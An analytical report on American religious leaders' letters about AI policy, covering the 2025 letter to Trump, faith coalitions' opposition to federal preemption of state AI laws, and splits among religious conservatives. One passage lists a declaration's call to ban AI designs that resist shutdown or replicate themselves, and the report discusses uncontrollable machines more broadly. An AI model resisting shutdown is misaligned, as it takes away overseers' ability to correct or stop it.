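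The letter had about a dozen signers on the day of release, 18 when Fox News covered it on 1 June, and 32 on the Future of Life Institute's page by January 2026. Nine of the 32 listed a position in Rodriguez's organisation or in the Assemblies of God, where he first became a pastor. No officer of the Southern Baptist Convention signed, and neither did Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, who has joined Moore in later statements. The letter therefore reflects the views of part of the evangelical leadership, with strong representation from Rodriguez's own circle.

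### The argument

With its parts slightly rearranged, the signers' argument runs as follows:

1. AI is the greatest scientific breakthrough since the Industrial Revolution, and God has made Trump the world's leader partly to guide it.
2. It offers great promise but also "potential peril", especially as AGI approaches.
3. The signers favour science and prosperity, so they do not want AI development to slow. They want it "accelerating responsibly".
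4. The United States must win the AI race, but not "at any cost".
5. Developers should therefore work quickly on tools for medicine and other practical uses, but should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".
6. Trump should convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

The letter supports step 2 with other people's warnings. The signers mention hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and Sam Altman's suggestion that AI could plausibly end the world. They also cite "our friend Elon Musk", who was influential in Trump's circle at the time but fell out publicly with Trump about two weeks later. Pastors have to rely on experts here, but they could have explained why researchers expect to lose control of AI. The letter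 gives no other argument that might persuade a reader who thinks Altman exaggerates for publicity.

Step 6 is much weaker than step 5. If there are machines that nobody should build, the obvious remedy is a rule against building them, and a council can only recommend one. The signers also allow Trump to "delegate authority" to an existing agency, which might have the power to stop a company, but the task they describe is to convene leaders who will pay attention to ethics.

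### Whether the demands are consistent

The signers do not say what the AI race is meant to achieve. If winning means that American hospitals, factories and laboratories make better use of AI than anyone else's, their demands are consistent, because a country can lead the world in using AI to read scans and design drugs without building anything that could escape control.

Trump, however, has treated the AI race as a race to reach AGI before China. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival and needs a year to learn how to control its next system. Building the system now would break the signers' rule against uncontrollable machines, but waiting could mean losing, and the signers write of winning that "There is no alternative." They also write that victory must not come at any cost, which must mean that some ways of winning are worse than losing. They don't say which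 of these two statements takes priority when they conflict.

The signers could give a good answer, which is that a country doesn't win by building a machine it can't control. The American company would gain nothing lasting from its six-month lead, because the machine would not serve the United States or anyone else. This removes the reason to go first, but it doesn't protect Americans from a Chinese company that builds such a machine anyway, so the signers would still need some way to restrain the rival.

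The phrase "nobody knows how to control" is also a problem because control comes in degrees. A company might have control methods that worked in every test but could still fail on a more capable system. Its executives would tell Trump they knew how to control the system, while some of their researchers might disagree. The letter gives him no way to decide who is right.

Several policies could serve both demands to some extent:

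| Policy | Effect on the race | Effect on uncontrollable machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public funding for research on controlling AI | Probably helps, because customers want systems that do as they are told | Helps, but does not stop a company that builds first |
| Limits on exporting advanced chips | Slows rivals | Buys time, which American companies may not spend on safety |
| Licences for only the most capable systems | Leaves most tools alone but could delay the leading companies | Stops them in the United States if the tests are good |
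| A verified agreement with China | Takes superintelligence out of the race | Stops them in both countries if inspections work |

None of these is enough alone. Combining domestic licences with either chip limits or an international agreement would come closest, because it would restrain American companies without simply handing the lead to China. It would be reasonable to call that "accelerating responsibly" if the signers accept some delay at the frontier. Some of them might not, since they say they don't want the AI revolution to slow.

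The letter's distinction between AI tools and superintelligence does little to prevent unemployment. An insurer could replace its claims handlers with a cheap, reliable tool, which is what the signers want companies to develop rapidly. Trump could therefore follow their advice on dangerous machines exactly and still get the mass unemployment that Gates predicted. The signers warn against a world where work is unnecessary, but they request no help for people who lose their jobs on the way there.

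### Moore's explanation of the letter

Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States to move faster than any other country so that it and its allies would "dominate this new age". He also wanted real plans to measure and manage the risks, among which he named the use of AI as a weapon, disruption of knowledge-work jobs, and uncontrollable machines.

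He also feared too much caution. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the United States had in effect stopped for 30 years because of "bad, paranoid policy". The comparison is stronger than he made it, because the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to frighten the public. Someone who wants AI to develop quickly should worry that one disaster could have the same effect, and might accept strict safety rules to prevent one. The United States also licenses its reactors, so a person can object to paranoid policy and still accept licensing.

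Moore wanted the council to be non-partisan, chosen on merit and independent of lobbyists, with a main goal other than "economic or security dominance". He also wanted his country to dominate, but Trump already had plenty of people to advise him on beating China, so it makes sense that the council would have a different job. This would have left it in a weak position in any dispute, however. If its members advised against a system that the generals and the companies wanted, Trump would have had to choose, and the signers had already told him that there was no alternative to winning.

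### Requests the signers did not make

The signers do not ask for a law, a licence, a compulsory safety test or a pause, and they propose no penalty for companies that build the machines they oppose. They hope the government is keeping AI away from "nefarious actors", but do not suggest how. They also do not mention state regulation, although the House of Representatives voted the next day for a moratorium on state AI laws.

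There is a case for making a modest request. A president who dislikes regulation might agree to a council, which could later recommend something stronger. Moore and Rodriguez also had good relations with Trump to protect, and demanding licences could have put them among his opponents. But a modest request is easy to ignore, because without a deadline or a specific rule, nobody could say when Trump had refused it.

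In May 2026, a year after the letter, more than 60 of Trump's other supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, more bluntly urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them, Axios reported. Their request was specific enough for an official to start drafting a rule from it, while the 2025 letter contains nothing comparable.

### "Divine Providence" as persuasion

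The signers call Trump "the AI President" and write that he is the world's leader "by Divine Providence to also guide AI". They add that God has positioned him for "such a time as this".

The praise presents caution as part of Trump's greatness, so he could change course without admitting that he had been wrong. It also shows the signers' loyalty before they disagree with him, and their remarks about being pro-science and pro-prosperity similarly counter the charge that religious people fear technology. Most of all, the praise implies an obligation, because if God put Trump in office to guide AI, he can't leave that job to the companies.

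The phrase "such a time as this" comes from the Book of Esther. Esther, a Jewish queen of Persia, has learned of a plot to kill her people, and her cousin Mordecai wants her to risk her life by pleading with the king. He warns her that if she keeps silent, help will come from somewhere else and she will perish, then asks who knows whether she has become queen for such a time as this. The signers turn his question into a statement of belief and leave out the warning.

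In ordinary Christian doctrine, holding office by God's providence is no special honour. Paul wrote in Romans, under Nero, that all governing authorities come from God, and a Christian who believes this would have to say the same of Joe Biden. The signers go further by claiming to know one of God's purposes for Trump. This is a risky way to persuade him, because a president who thinks God chose him to guide AI may conclude that his existing policy already does so, and nothing in the letter would show him otherwise.

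### How journalists and other Christians responded

Conservative outlets reported the letter sympathetically. Fox News reported its praise first and then its caution. NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, mentioned both guiding and constraining AI in its headline and counted four recommendations, though two of them mostly describe who should sit on the council and what they should discuss. It criticized the letter only for citing Musk in support, since he was promoting a humanoid robot as potentially "the biggest product ever".

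Time called the letter's language "adulatory" but noted that the signers' view of how to govern AI differed from Trump's. AFP's *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (2025) treated the letter as part of a wider movement, a reading consistent with the signers' own citation of Pope Leo XIV. In December, *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) listed it among Christian efforts that put their organisers in opposition to Trump's light-touch approach. That is a fair description of the signers' position on the machines they reject, but less fair of the rest of their position, since they also told Trump to win and not to slow down.

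The letter's language of providence seems to have attracted little criticism, but Christians have objected to similar language elsewhere. After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, the Dallas pastor Robert Jeffress told his congregation that God had spared him to call the nation back to its "Judeo-Christian foundation". Michigan Public (2024) reported that such language alarmed Amanda Tyler of the Baptist Joint Committee for Religious Liberty. In April 2026 Trump posted an image of himself as a figure resembling Jesus. *Christians condemn Trump post depicting him as Jesus-like figure* (Axios, 2026) quotes Paul Erickson, a Lutheran bishop in Milwaukee, as saying that the administration sought an "unholy and unhealthy alliance between political leadership and divine providence".

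Erickson's complaint would apply to the letter's opening paragraphs but less clearly to its purpose, because Moore and Rodriguez invoked providence to ask Trump for something, whereas Jeffress invoked it to celebrate him. A critic could reply that the flattery is still harmful, because people who have told their followers that God chose a man to guide AI will find it hard to say later that he is guiding it badly.

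### The White House's response

The White House does not seem to have answered the letter in public, and there is no sign that Trump formed the kind of council the signers wanted. Moore or Rodriguez may have raised the subject with him privately. Rodriguez still had access to Trump and was one of the pastors who prayed with him in the Oval Office on 5 March 2026. NHCLC's *Faith Leaders Gather in Oval Office to Pray for President* (2026) describes prayers for Trump, the country and the armed forces at a time of global conflict.

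The signers had said an existing council would do, and the obvious candidate was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump had created it by Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). He named its first 13 members in the same month as the Oval Office prayers. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Marc Andreessen, the investor who had mocked the pope's appeal to AI builders. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs.

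According to Scientific American, the 13 appointees include one university researcher and at least nine billionaires, and all but one are leading technology executives. None is a member of the clergy or an ethicist. The signers had asked for people "whose primary motivating concern is not commercial", and the panel is far from that description. Trump can still appoint others, but he made these first choices ten months after receiving the request.

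His later decisions were consistent with this. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed the alarm, according to *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (Aaron, 2026). CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* (2026) reports that industry leaders met him at the White House later that month and agreed to police themselves. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's engagement with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026).

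Trump could defend most of his AI policy by citing the letter. Like him, its signers did not want AI development to slow down. They proposed no specific rule for companies, so letting companies police themselves does not conflict with their requests. Trump has followed the parts of the letter he already agreed with, but he has ignored its proposal for a council and its warning about uncontrollable machines.

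In September 2026, Jeff Munroe addressed evangelicals in a Reformed Journal article about the lack of guardrails on AI, *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!* He wanted people to be "screaming from the rooftops" about the danger (Munroe, 2026). The signers of the 2025 letter had warned Trump 16 months earlier, though less forcefully than Munroe wanted.

### What Moore and Rodriguez have done since

Moore's demands hardened within five months. According to Hardin, Moore signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, asking for a prohibition instead of a council. This largely settles the ambiguity about the race, because he cannot want superintelligence prohibited and also want his country to build it first, though he could still want his country to win at everything else.

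Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted Moore's signature with the views of the White House. Kratsios had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI, and Sacks had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. Five months later, the two became co-chairs of Trump's science council.

The day after the superintelligence statement came out, Moore signed the joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome. Its signatories demanded human control of AI systems and called for independent evaluation of them. They also drew a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public, Christian Daily reported.

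In March 2026 Moore and his Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions, Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It contains most of what the 2025 letter lacked:

- a prohibition on superintelligence, on the same two conditions as the October statement;
- off-switches for powerful systems, and a ban on designs that can resist shutdown or replicate themselves;
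- independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, with "not industry self-regulation" spelled out;
- legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

Moore's endorsement doesn't prove that he strongly supported every clause, though his organisation, unlike one other, attached no note saying that parts of the liability section needed more work. Taken at face value, his position had moved in ten months from asking Trump to consult wise people to supporting prison for some executives. It also put him at odds with Trump when the companies promised that September to regulate themselves.

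In May 2026 Moore, by then also a vice chancellor at Pepperdine University in California, spoke at the Athens summit on AI ethics. He complained that a small group of people was making decisions for everyone else. "We have profit-motivated companies and politically motivated politicians," he said, in remarks published by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. He did not name Trump, but his criticism contrasts sharply with the idea of a leader placed by God to guide AI. The summit's organisers launched an initiative called Moral Compass, which the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* describes as a plan to bring religious and technical people together, train leaders and measure how well AI systems reflect ethical and religious values. The initiative gives people of faith their own forum, but the president has no obligation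 to pay attention to it.

Rodriguez seems to have made no public statement on AI since May 2025. He has kept advising Trump while criticising some of his immigration enforcement, which he calls "a challenge". He has shown that he can disagree with Trump in public and still get into the Oval Office.

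## Faith leaders' letters against federal limits on state AI laws

The day after Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published their letter to Trump, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Other religious leaders wrote to Congress to defend those laws, first in June 2025 and again that November, when the ban was proposed a second time. Congress dropped the ban both times. The White House and some members of Congress have since tried executive action and narrower bills, but religious groups have said much less about those.

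### A ten-year moratorium tied to broadband money

House Republicans put the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that Trump wanted Congress to finish by 4 July 2025. The House passed it narrowly, as CFO Dive reported. Because it was a budget reconciliation bill, the Senate could pass it by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, and the moratorium appears to be one. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, got past the rule by tying the moratorium to federal grants.

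The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which has about $42 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes a first Senate version in which states had to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws to stay eligible for additional BEAD money. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee later explained a revised version in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. States would have to pause enforcement for ten years only if they chose to take a share of a new $500 million fund, and the committee called this voluntary. Opponents warned that a state that took the new money and then regulated AI could also lose its original BEAD grant.

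It mattered a great deal whether the money at stake was $500 million or $42 billion. Split equally among fifty states, that is $10 million or $840 million each. A governor might give up $10 million to keep the state's AI laws, but probably not $840 million. If the pause really was voluntary, however, it would not have achieved its purpose, because California could have declined the money and kept writing rules that companies follow everywhere.

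In the last days of June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Critics pointed out that the exemptions did not cover any law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law against AI voice cloning burdens those systems by design. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, in trying to remove the moratorium.

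The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because by then they had little to gain from voting for the losing side. Cruz voted with the majority, although he said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

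### The Logos & Sofia letter of June 2025

The Logos & Sofia coalition, a working group of faith leaders interested in technology policy, wrote to the four leaders of Congress on 23 June 2025, eight days before the vote. Fourteen people and one organisation signed the letter, including Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Imam Abdullah Antepli of Duke University, and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

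The signers' main argument was that "those closest to a community are often best positioned to discern its needs". Catholics would recognise this as subsidiarity, but the signers credited the American Founders, who wanted the federal government to share power with the states. They added that states have often tested policies that later became national. The signers expected that if Congress stopped the states from regulating AI in schools, courts, hospitals and homes, large technology companies would make most of the decisions instead.

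Some state laws support the claim about local knowledge. Tennessee moved early to protect singers' voices because of Nashville's music industry. Arkansas requires self-driving cars to be able to cross railway lines safely, a need that a legislator from Manhattan might have overlooked. But the argument depends on the word "often". It supports state rules about using AI much better than state rules about building it. The signers did not separate the two, and did not have to, because the moratorium covered both.

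The signers also wrote that the ban "would create silence" by shutting out communities of faith. That overstates its effect, because pastors and rabbis could still have lobbied Congress, and ordinary fraud laws would still have applied to people who used AI to commit fraud. Their complaint that Congress would take power from the states without using it was stronger.

They asked for a federal framework that would do four things:

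- safeguard children from "predatory digital environments";
- protect people from AI-made intimate or pornographic images of them;
- defend workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making";
- uphold the right of states to try out policies of their own.

The request about workers concerns people who have jobs, such as a warehouse packer whose employer's software cuts her shifts without explanation. It would not help a packer replaced by a robot. The signers mentioned the dignity of work but did not ask for help for the unemployed or mention mass job loss, superintelligence or loss of control. The letter to Trump a month earlier had almost the opposite emphasis. It warned about uncontrollable machines and a world without work but did not mention deepfakes or workplace software.

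This narrow focus made practical sense. The moratorium threatened laws that states already had or were likely to pass, which in June 2025 were mostly about deepfakes and protecting children and consumers. A senator who considered superintelligence science fiction could still oppose a moratorium that cancelled a law against fake pornography.

The letter contains very little theology. The signers wrote that they neither fear nor worship AI, and called it a tool for people to steward wisely, but they did not quote scripture or use the word "God". Almost any secular defender of state governments could have written most of the letter. The lack of theology made it easier for a Muslim, Latter-day Saints and evangelicals to sign the same text.

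### The position of the National Association of Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals, whose president signed the letter, also published its own statement and invited readers to write to Congress. The statement included doctrine that the coalition had left out, saying that people are made in the image of God and machines are not, and that technology must serve the dignity this gives people.

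The association holds that "both federal and state governments have important roles to play" in protecting people from harm, and it objected to Congress removing the states' role. It also criticised the link with broadband, which it said would press states to give up their authority in return for essential infrastructure. That description was fair for the first Senate version but more debatable for the revised one, because it depended on whether the federal government could take back a state's original grant.

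This position leaves the National Association of Evangelicals free to support federal laws. In 2026 it joined the same coalition in urging the House to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate had already passed unanimously. The act would give victims of AI-generated sexual images a right to sue in every state, so it fits the coalition's second request.

### The defence bill and the Word & Wisdom letter

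Republicans tried again in the autumn to override state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language they wanted to add to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes this bill every year, so a controversial provision in it has a good chance of becoming law. This time Trump publicly backed the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

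The Word & Wisdom coalition sent its letter on 24 November. The coalition is almost certainly the June one with its name translated, since *logos* and *sophia* are Greek for "word" and "wisdom", and all fourteen June signers except Antepli signed again. Most of the text is also the same, including the argument about closeness to a community and all four requests. The main change is that the signers replaced the paragraph on broadband with a complaint that Congress was "slipping this provision into must-pass legislation" after the Senate had rejected it by 99 to 1.

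The list of signers changed much more. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* gives the total as 43 faith leaders, but the letter has 46 names, apparently because MacKenzie counted three pairs of joint signers as one each. Nineteen of the signers are rabbis, while no rabbis had signed in June. A few Catholics, more Latter-day Saints and a co-founder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative also joined.

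The most politically notable new signer was Mat Staver, founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group known for its lawsuits over abortion and religious liberty. A vice president of the group's lobbying arm also signed. Staver probably disagrees with several of the rabbis on most other subjects. His signature made it harder to dismiss the letter as the work of religious moderates, as a Republican might have done in June.

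Nobody who signed either coalition letter was among the 32 signers of the letter to Trump hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The two groups had ties, though, since Kim and Gabriel Salguero had signed the joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome with Johnnie Moore a month before the second letter. Moore and Rodriguez may have stayed out of the argument over state laws to avoid opposing a policy Trump supported, or perhaps because nobody asked them to sign.

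Because the November letter reused the June text, it did not mention an important change. California had since passed a law requiring major AI developers to explain how they would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Blocking state laws would therefore have blocked one of the few American laws aimed at the danger Kim had in mind a month earlier, when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The coalition could have added a sentence about the law, though some of the 43 might then have declined to sign. As it stands, nothing in the letter suggests that any of them worry about catastrophic risk.

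The negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill, whose text they released on 7 December. Four days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

The order revived the link with broadband that the coalition had just dropped from its letter. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No faith coalition seems to have sent a similar letter against the order. A letter would have been less useful because Congress had no vote on the order and Trump had already decided.

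Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, although ABC News had seen no sign of a lawsuit against a state by June 2026. Colorado then replaced the law before any court ruled, so the order may have had an effect without the administration winning a case.

The main federal steps since the order, together with Colorado's response, are these:

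| Date | Step | Consequence for state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None unless Congress acts |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs a replacement for its 2024 AI law | Removes many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group |
| June 2026 | Two House members publish a draft called the Great American AI Act | Would block state rules on developing AI models for three years |
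| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a policy statement | Would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| 23 July 2026 | The same two members and four others introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would block new state duties for developers in three areas |
| 19 November 2026 | One of the two proposes "floor preemption" | Would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one |

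The two members are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group thought their first draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of it.

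More than 130 organisations signed *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 18 June. The only two clearly religious signatories were the Media Justice Ministry of the United Church of Christ, a mainline Protestant denomination, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which works with investors. The NAE, Liberty Counsel and the Word & Wisdom coalition did not sign.

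Faith leaders who had signed in 2025 kept writing to Congress about other issues, including in the DEFIANCE Act letter. In April 2026, twenty religious leaders and scholars asked the armed services committees for a law requiring a person to approve any strike on a target that AI recommends. They allowed for exceptions such as missile defence, which avoids the difficulty with the Catholic bishops' request for human control of "any weapon system". At least ten of the twenty had signed the November letter. Another signer, Ray Kim of the International Center for Religion & Diplomacy, also signed the letter to Trump.

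The FRONTIER Act is a harder case for the coalition than the 2025 moratorium was. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a national framework based on risk. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place general laws, protections for minors, and state rules for the people and businesses that use AI. Those users include an employer who uses scheduling software and a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate. States could therefore still provide most of what the coalition asked for in its first three requests.

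Under the bill, states would lose the power to add safety rules for the most advanced models, a subject the coalition's letters do not address. For someone who fears losing control of AI, that is a stronger reason to object to the bill than any in the letters. The objection would mostly disappear under floor preemption, where federal law sets a minimum and states can add stricter rules. That is close to the federal framework the coalition wanted, one that would "strengthen—not supplant" the states.

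Even a federal law that only set minimum standards would leave room for dispute. If a state required companies to publish their safety plans, and federal law required a confidential audit instead, lawyers could argue for years over which rule was more protective.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the House referred it to committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

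### The case for temporary preemption

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, led 43 organisations in making the opposite case to Congress on 28 January 2026. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), they asked for federal law to temporarily override some state laws written specifically for AI. The signers include technology trade associations, think tanks, and groups for veterans and older people. None is clearly a religious organisation. Religious people who favour preemption may see no reason to argue for it on religious grounds.

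States had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and the signers repeated the usual warnings about a few states setting rules for everyone and the country falling behind its rivals. They also gave three other reasons:

- Companies pass the cost of following many different laws on to customers.
- Large firms can absorb that cost, but start-ups can't, so state rules reduce competition.
- Existing laws and federal agencies would still apply while Congress wrote a lasting framework.

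The coalition's letters predate these points but contain answers to some of them. Both sides claim to be defending democracy. The January signers object that Californian legislators make rules for people who never voted for them, while the faith leaders object that a ban would stop people from acting through their own elected legislators. The January complaint is a reason for Congress to write a national standard, but a weak reason to ban state laws while there isn't one.

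Both sides also say they oppose concentrated power. The faith leaders think a ban would leave a few large companies in control of AI, while the January signers think regulation protects those companies from smaller rivals. Which side is right depends on the law. California's rules on catastrophic risk apply to major developers, so they are unlikely to affect a start-up with five employees. Colorado's original law, which dealt with discrimination in housing, jobs and education, was much broader and could have burdened a small firm. The largest gap in the faith leaders' case is that they never discuss compliance costs.

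The most important disagreement is probably over how a pause would affect Congress. The January signers say it would create space for careful legislation. But companies that face many different state laws have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single federal law, and a pause would remove that reason. A short pause with a fixed end could preserve some of it, because companies would know that the state laws were coming back. The January signers do not say how long their pause should last, and the 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years.

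The groups that opposed the Great American AI Act added an argument that the faith leaders had not made. The sponsors wanted to block state rules on how companies develop AI but not on how people deploy it. The opponents replied that the two can't be separated in practice. If a state forbids chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon, the company has to train its model to refuse, and training is development. They also feared that a state attorney general with a small budget would drop a case rather than spend years arguing about the difference. They overstate the point about training a little, since companies can also check users' ages or filter a model's output. But a company with good lawyers would certainly argue that such a rule regulates development.

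The faith leaders' case against a long ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, is much stronger than the case for it. Their case against a strict national standard is weaker, and they don't really argue against one, since they say they want a strong federal framework.

### Whether the letters affected the outcome

Faith leaders opposed two attempts to preempt state AI laws, and Congress dropped both, but so many others opposed them that the outcome is weak evidence of the faith leaders' influence. In 2025 the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all fifty states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigned against it, says it helped to organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators.

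Explanations of the Senate vote tend to credit these other opponents. Insurance Journal points to state lawmakers and attorneys general. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes a relentless campaign by conservatives, including governors, think tanks and social groups. Axios emphasises the broadband money and the gap in Blackburn's compromise. Cruz blamed China, the governor of California and a teachers' union leader, among others.

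Blackburn's explanation is the most useful, because her change of mind sank the compromise. *Senate strikes potential AI moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that until Congress passes its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The coalition had argued much the same, but so had child-safety groups, and the timing suggests that they had more influence on her. Blackburn agreed to the five-year pause several days after the coalition's letter, and gave it up after child-safety and consumer groups attacked its wording. If the faith leaders had persuaded her, she would probably not have made the deal.

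The November letter is even harder to assess because state legislators sent their own letter the same day. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 36 attorneys general, including those of Tennessee, Utah and South Carolina, followed a day later. A group of House Democrats included faith leaders in its list of opponents of the 2025 moratorium that week, which shows that some members of Congress had noticed them, but these members already agreed with them.

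Some religious groups also opposed the moratorium outside faith coalitions. The Minnesota Family Council, a Christian policy group, and C-Fam, a socially conservative and largely Catholic group, signed a child-safety letter against it. If that letter influenced a senator, these groups deserve some of the credit.

The vote can't show who had influence, because 99 senators voted the same way. A researcher would need to know each senator's position before 23 June and again before Blackburn's deal collapsed. Party leaders' private vote counts might show this. If senators with many evangelical constituents shifted more than similar senators without them, that would be some evidence of evangelical influence, particularly if they shifted before the governors and child-safety groups wrote. Other useful evidence would include records of calls and meetings, the number of people who used the NAE's page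 to write to Congress, and interviews with the staff who advised Blackburn.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the religious message. An advocacy group could randomly assign legislative districts so that constituents send a letter from clergy in some, the same letter from a secular group in others, and no letter in the rest. It could then compare the legislators' votes on a bill that divided them. The coalition's text would suit this well because it would need few changes to pass as secular.

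Events in 2026 suggest that the coalition was not essential. Hardly any religious bodies had joined the campaign against the first draft of the Great American AI Act, but its sponsors still introduced a narrower bill seven weeks after that draft. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because the draft was already milder than the 2025 moratorium and a Democrat had helped write it.

The letters probably helped a little. Walter Kim and Mat Staver could reassure a religious Republican that opposing Cruz did not mean siding with the governor of California. But seventeen Republican governors could offer the same reassurance, and a senator has more to fear from a governor of the same party than from a letter signed by 43 faith leaders.

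## Why religious conservatives disagree about deregulating AI

Religious conservatives in the United States disagree about AI largely because most of them hold conflicting commitments. Belief in free markets, rivalry with China, distrust of regulators and loyalty to Donald Trump are reasons to leave AI companies alone. But the same people want to protect children, think God made people to work, prefer local to distant government, and distrust large technology companies. AI makes the conflict hard to avoid because the companies they distrust are also the ones competing with China.

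### How the commitments conflict

Free-market groups object to the cost of following many different state laws, and *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* also argues that the patchwork threatens national security.

Religious conservatives have long made exceptions to the free market. Many supported state laws that make pornography sites check their visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Those laws impose costs on small and large companies, but their supporters think protecting children is worth the expense. Someone who accepts that reasoning has no objection in principle to a law that keeps 13-year-olds away from sexual chatbots.

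Many Christians have an extra reason to care about rivalry with China, because the Chinese government jails pastors of unregistered churches. But people who want to beat China do not always want less regulation. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Luke Nicastro's August 2026 article in The American Conservative, describes a dispute over whether American firms should sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia support the sales. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute are otherwise friendly to AI, but they are more worried about China and want the government to block the sales.

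Religious conservatives who distrust regulators often do so because of past conflicts with government. The Obama administration fought a group of Catholic nuns, the Little Sisters of the Poor, over insurance cover for contraception, and several states closed churches during the pandemic. Any AI agency that Republicans set up would eventually answer to a Democratic president. But conservatives also distrust technology companies, because social media platforms banned Trump in 2021. Religious conservatives' views on regulating AI may depend on whether they expect worse treatment from the government or from technology companies.

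Conservatives who are loyal to Trump can still support limits on AI by trying to change his mind. INODS Unveil, a Japanese research site, summarises CNN's account of a clash in Vice President Vance's office in November 2025, in which Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and Trump ally, accused Sacks of trying to force AI policy through without Congress. Trump's order against state AI laws the next month exempted rules on child protection and data centres.

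One person can face all of these conflicts. Suppose a county commissioner in Ohio, also a deacon at his church, has to vote on a data centre. A farmer wants to sell the land, and the commissioner believes in property rights. He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. But his neighbours fear higher electricity bills, and they elected him to look after the county. Another article in The American Conservative supports the neighbours' position, calling a politics that ignores ratepayers and towns "abstraction with venture funding". The commissioner might approve the project if the company paid for its own power, but that compromise would not answer the objection of someone who thinks the machines inside are dangerous.

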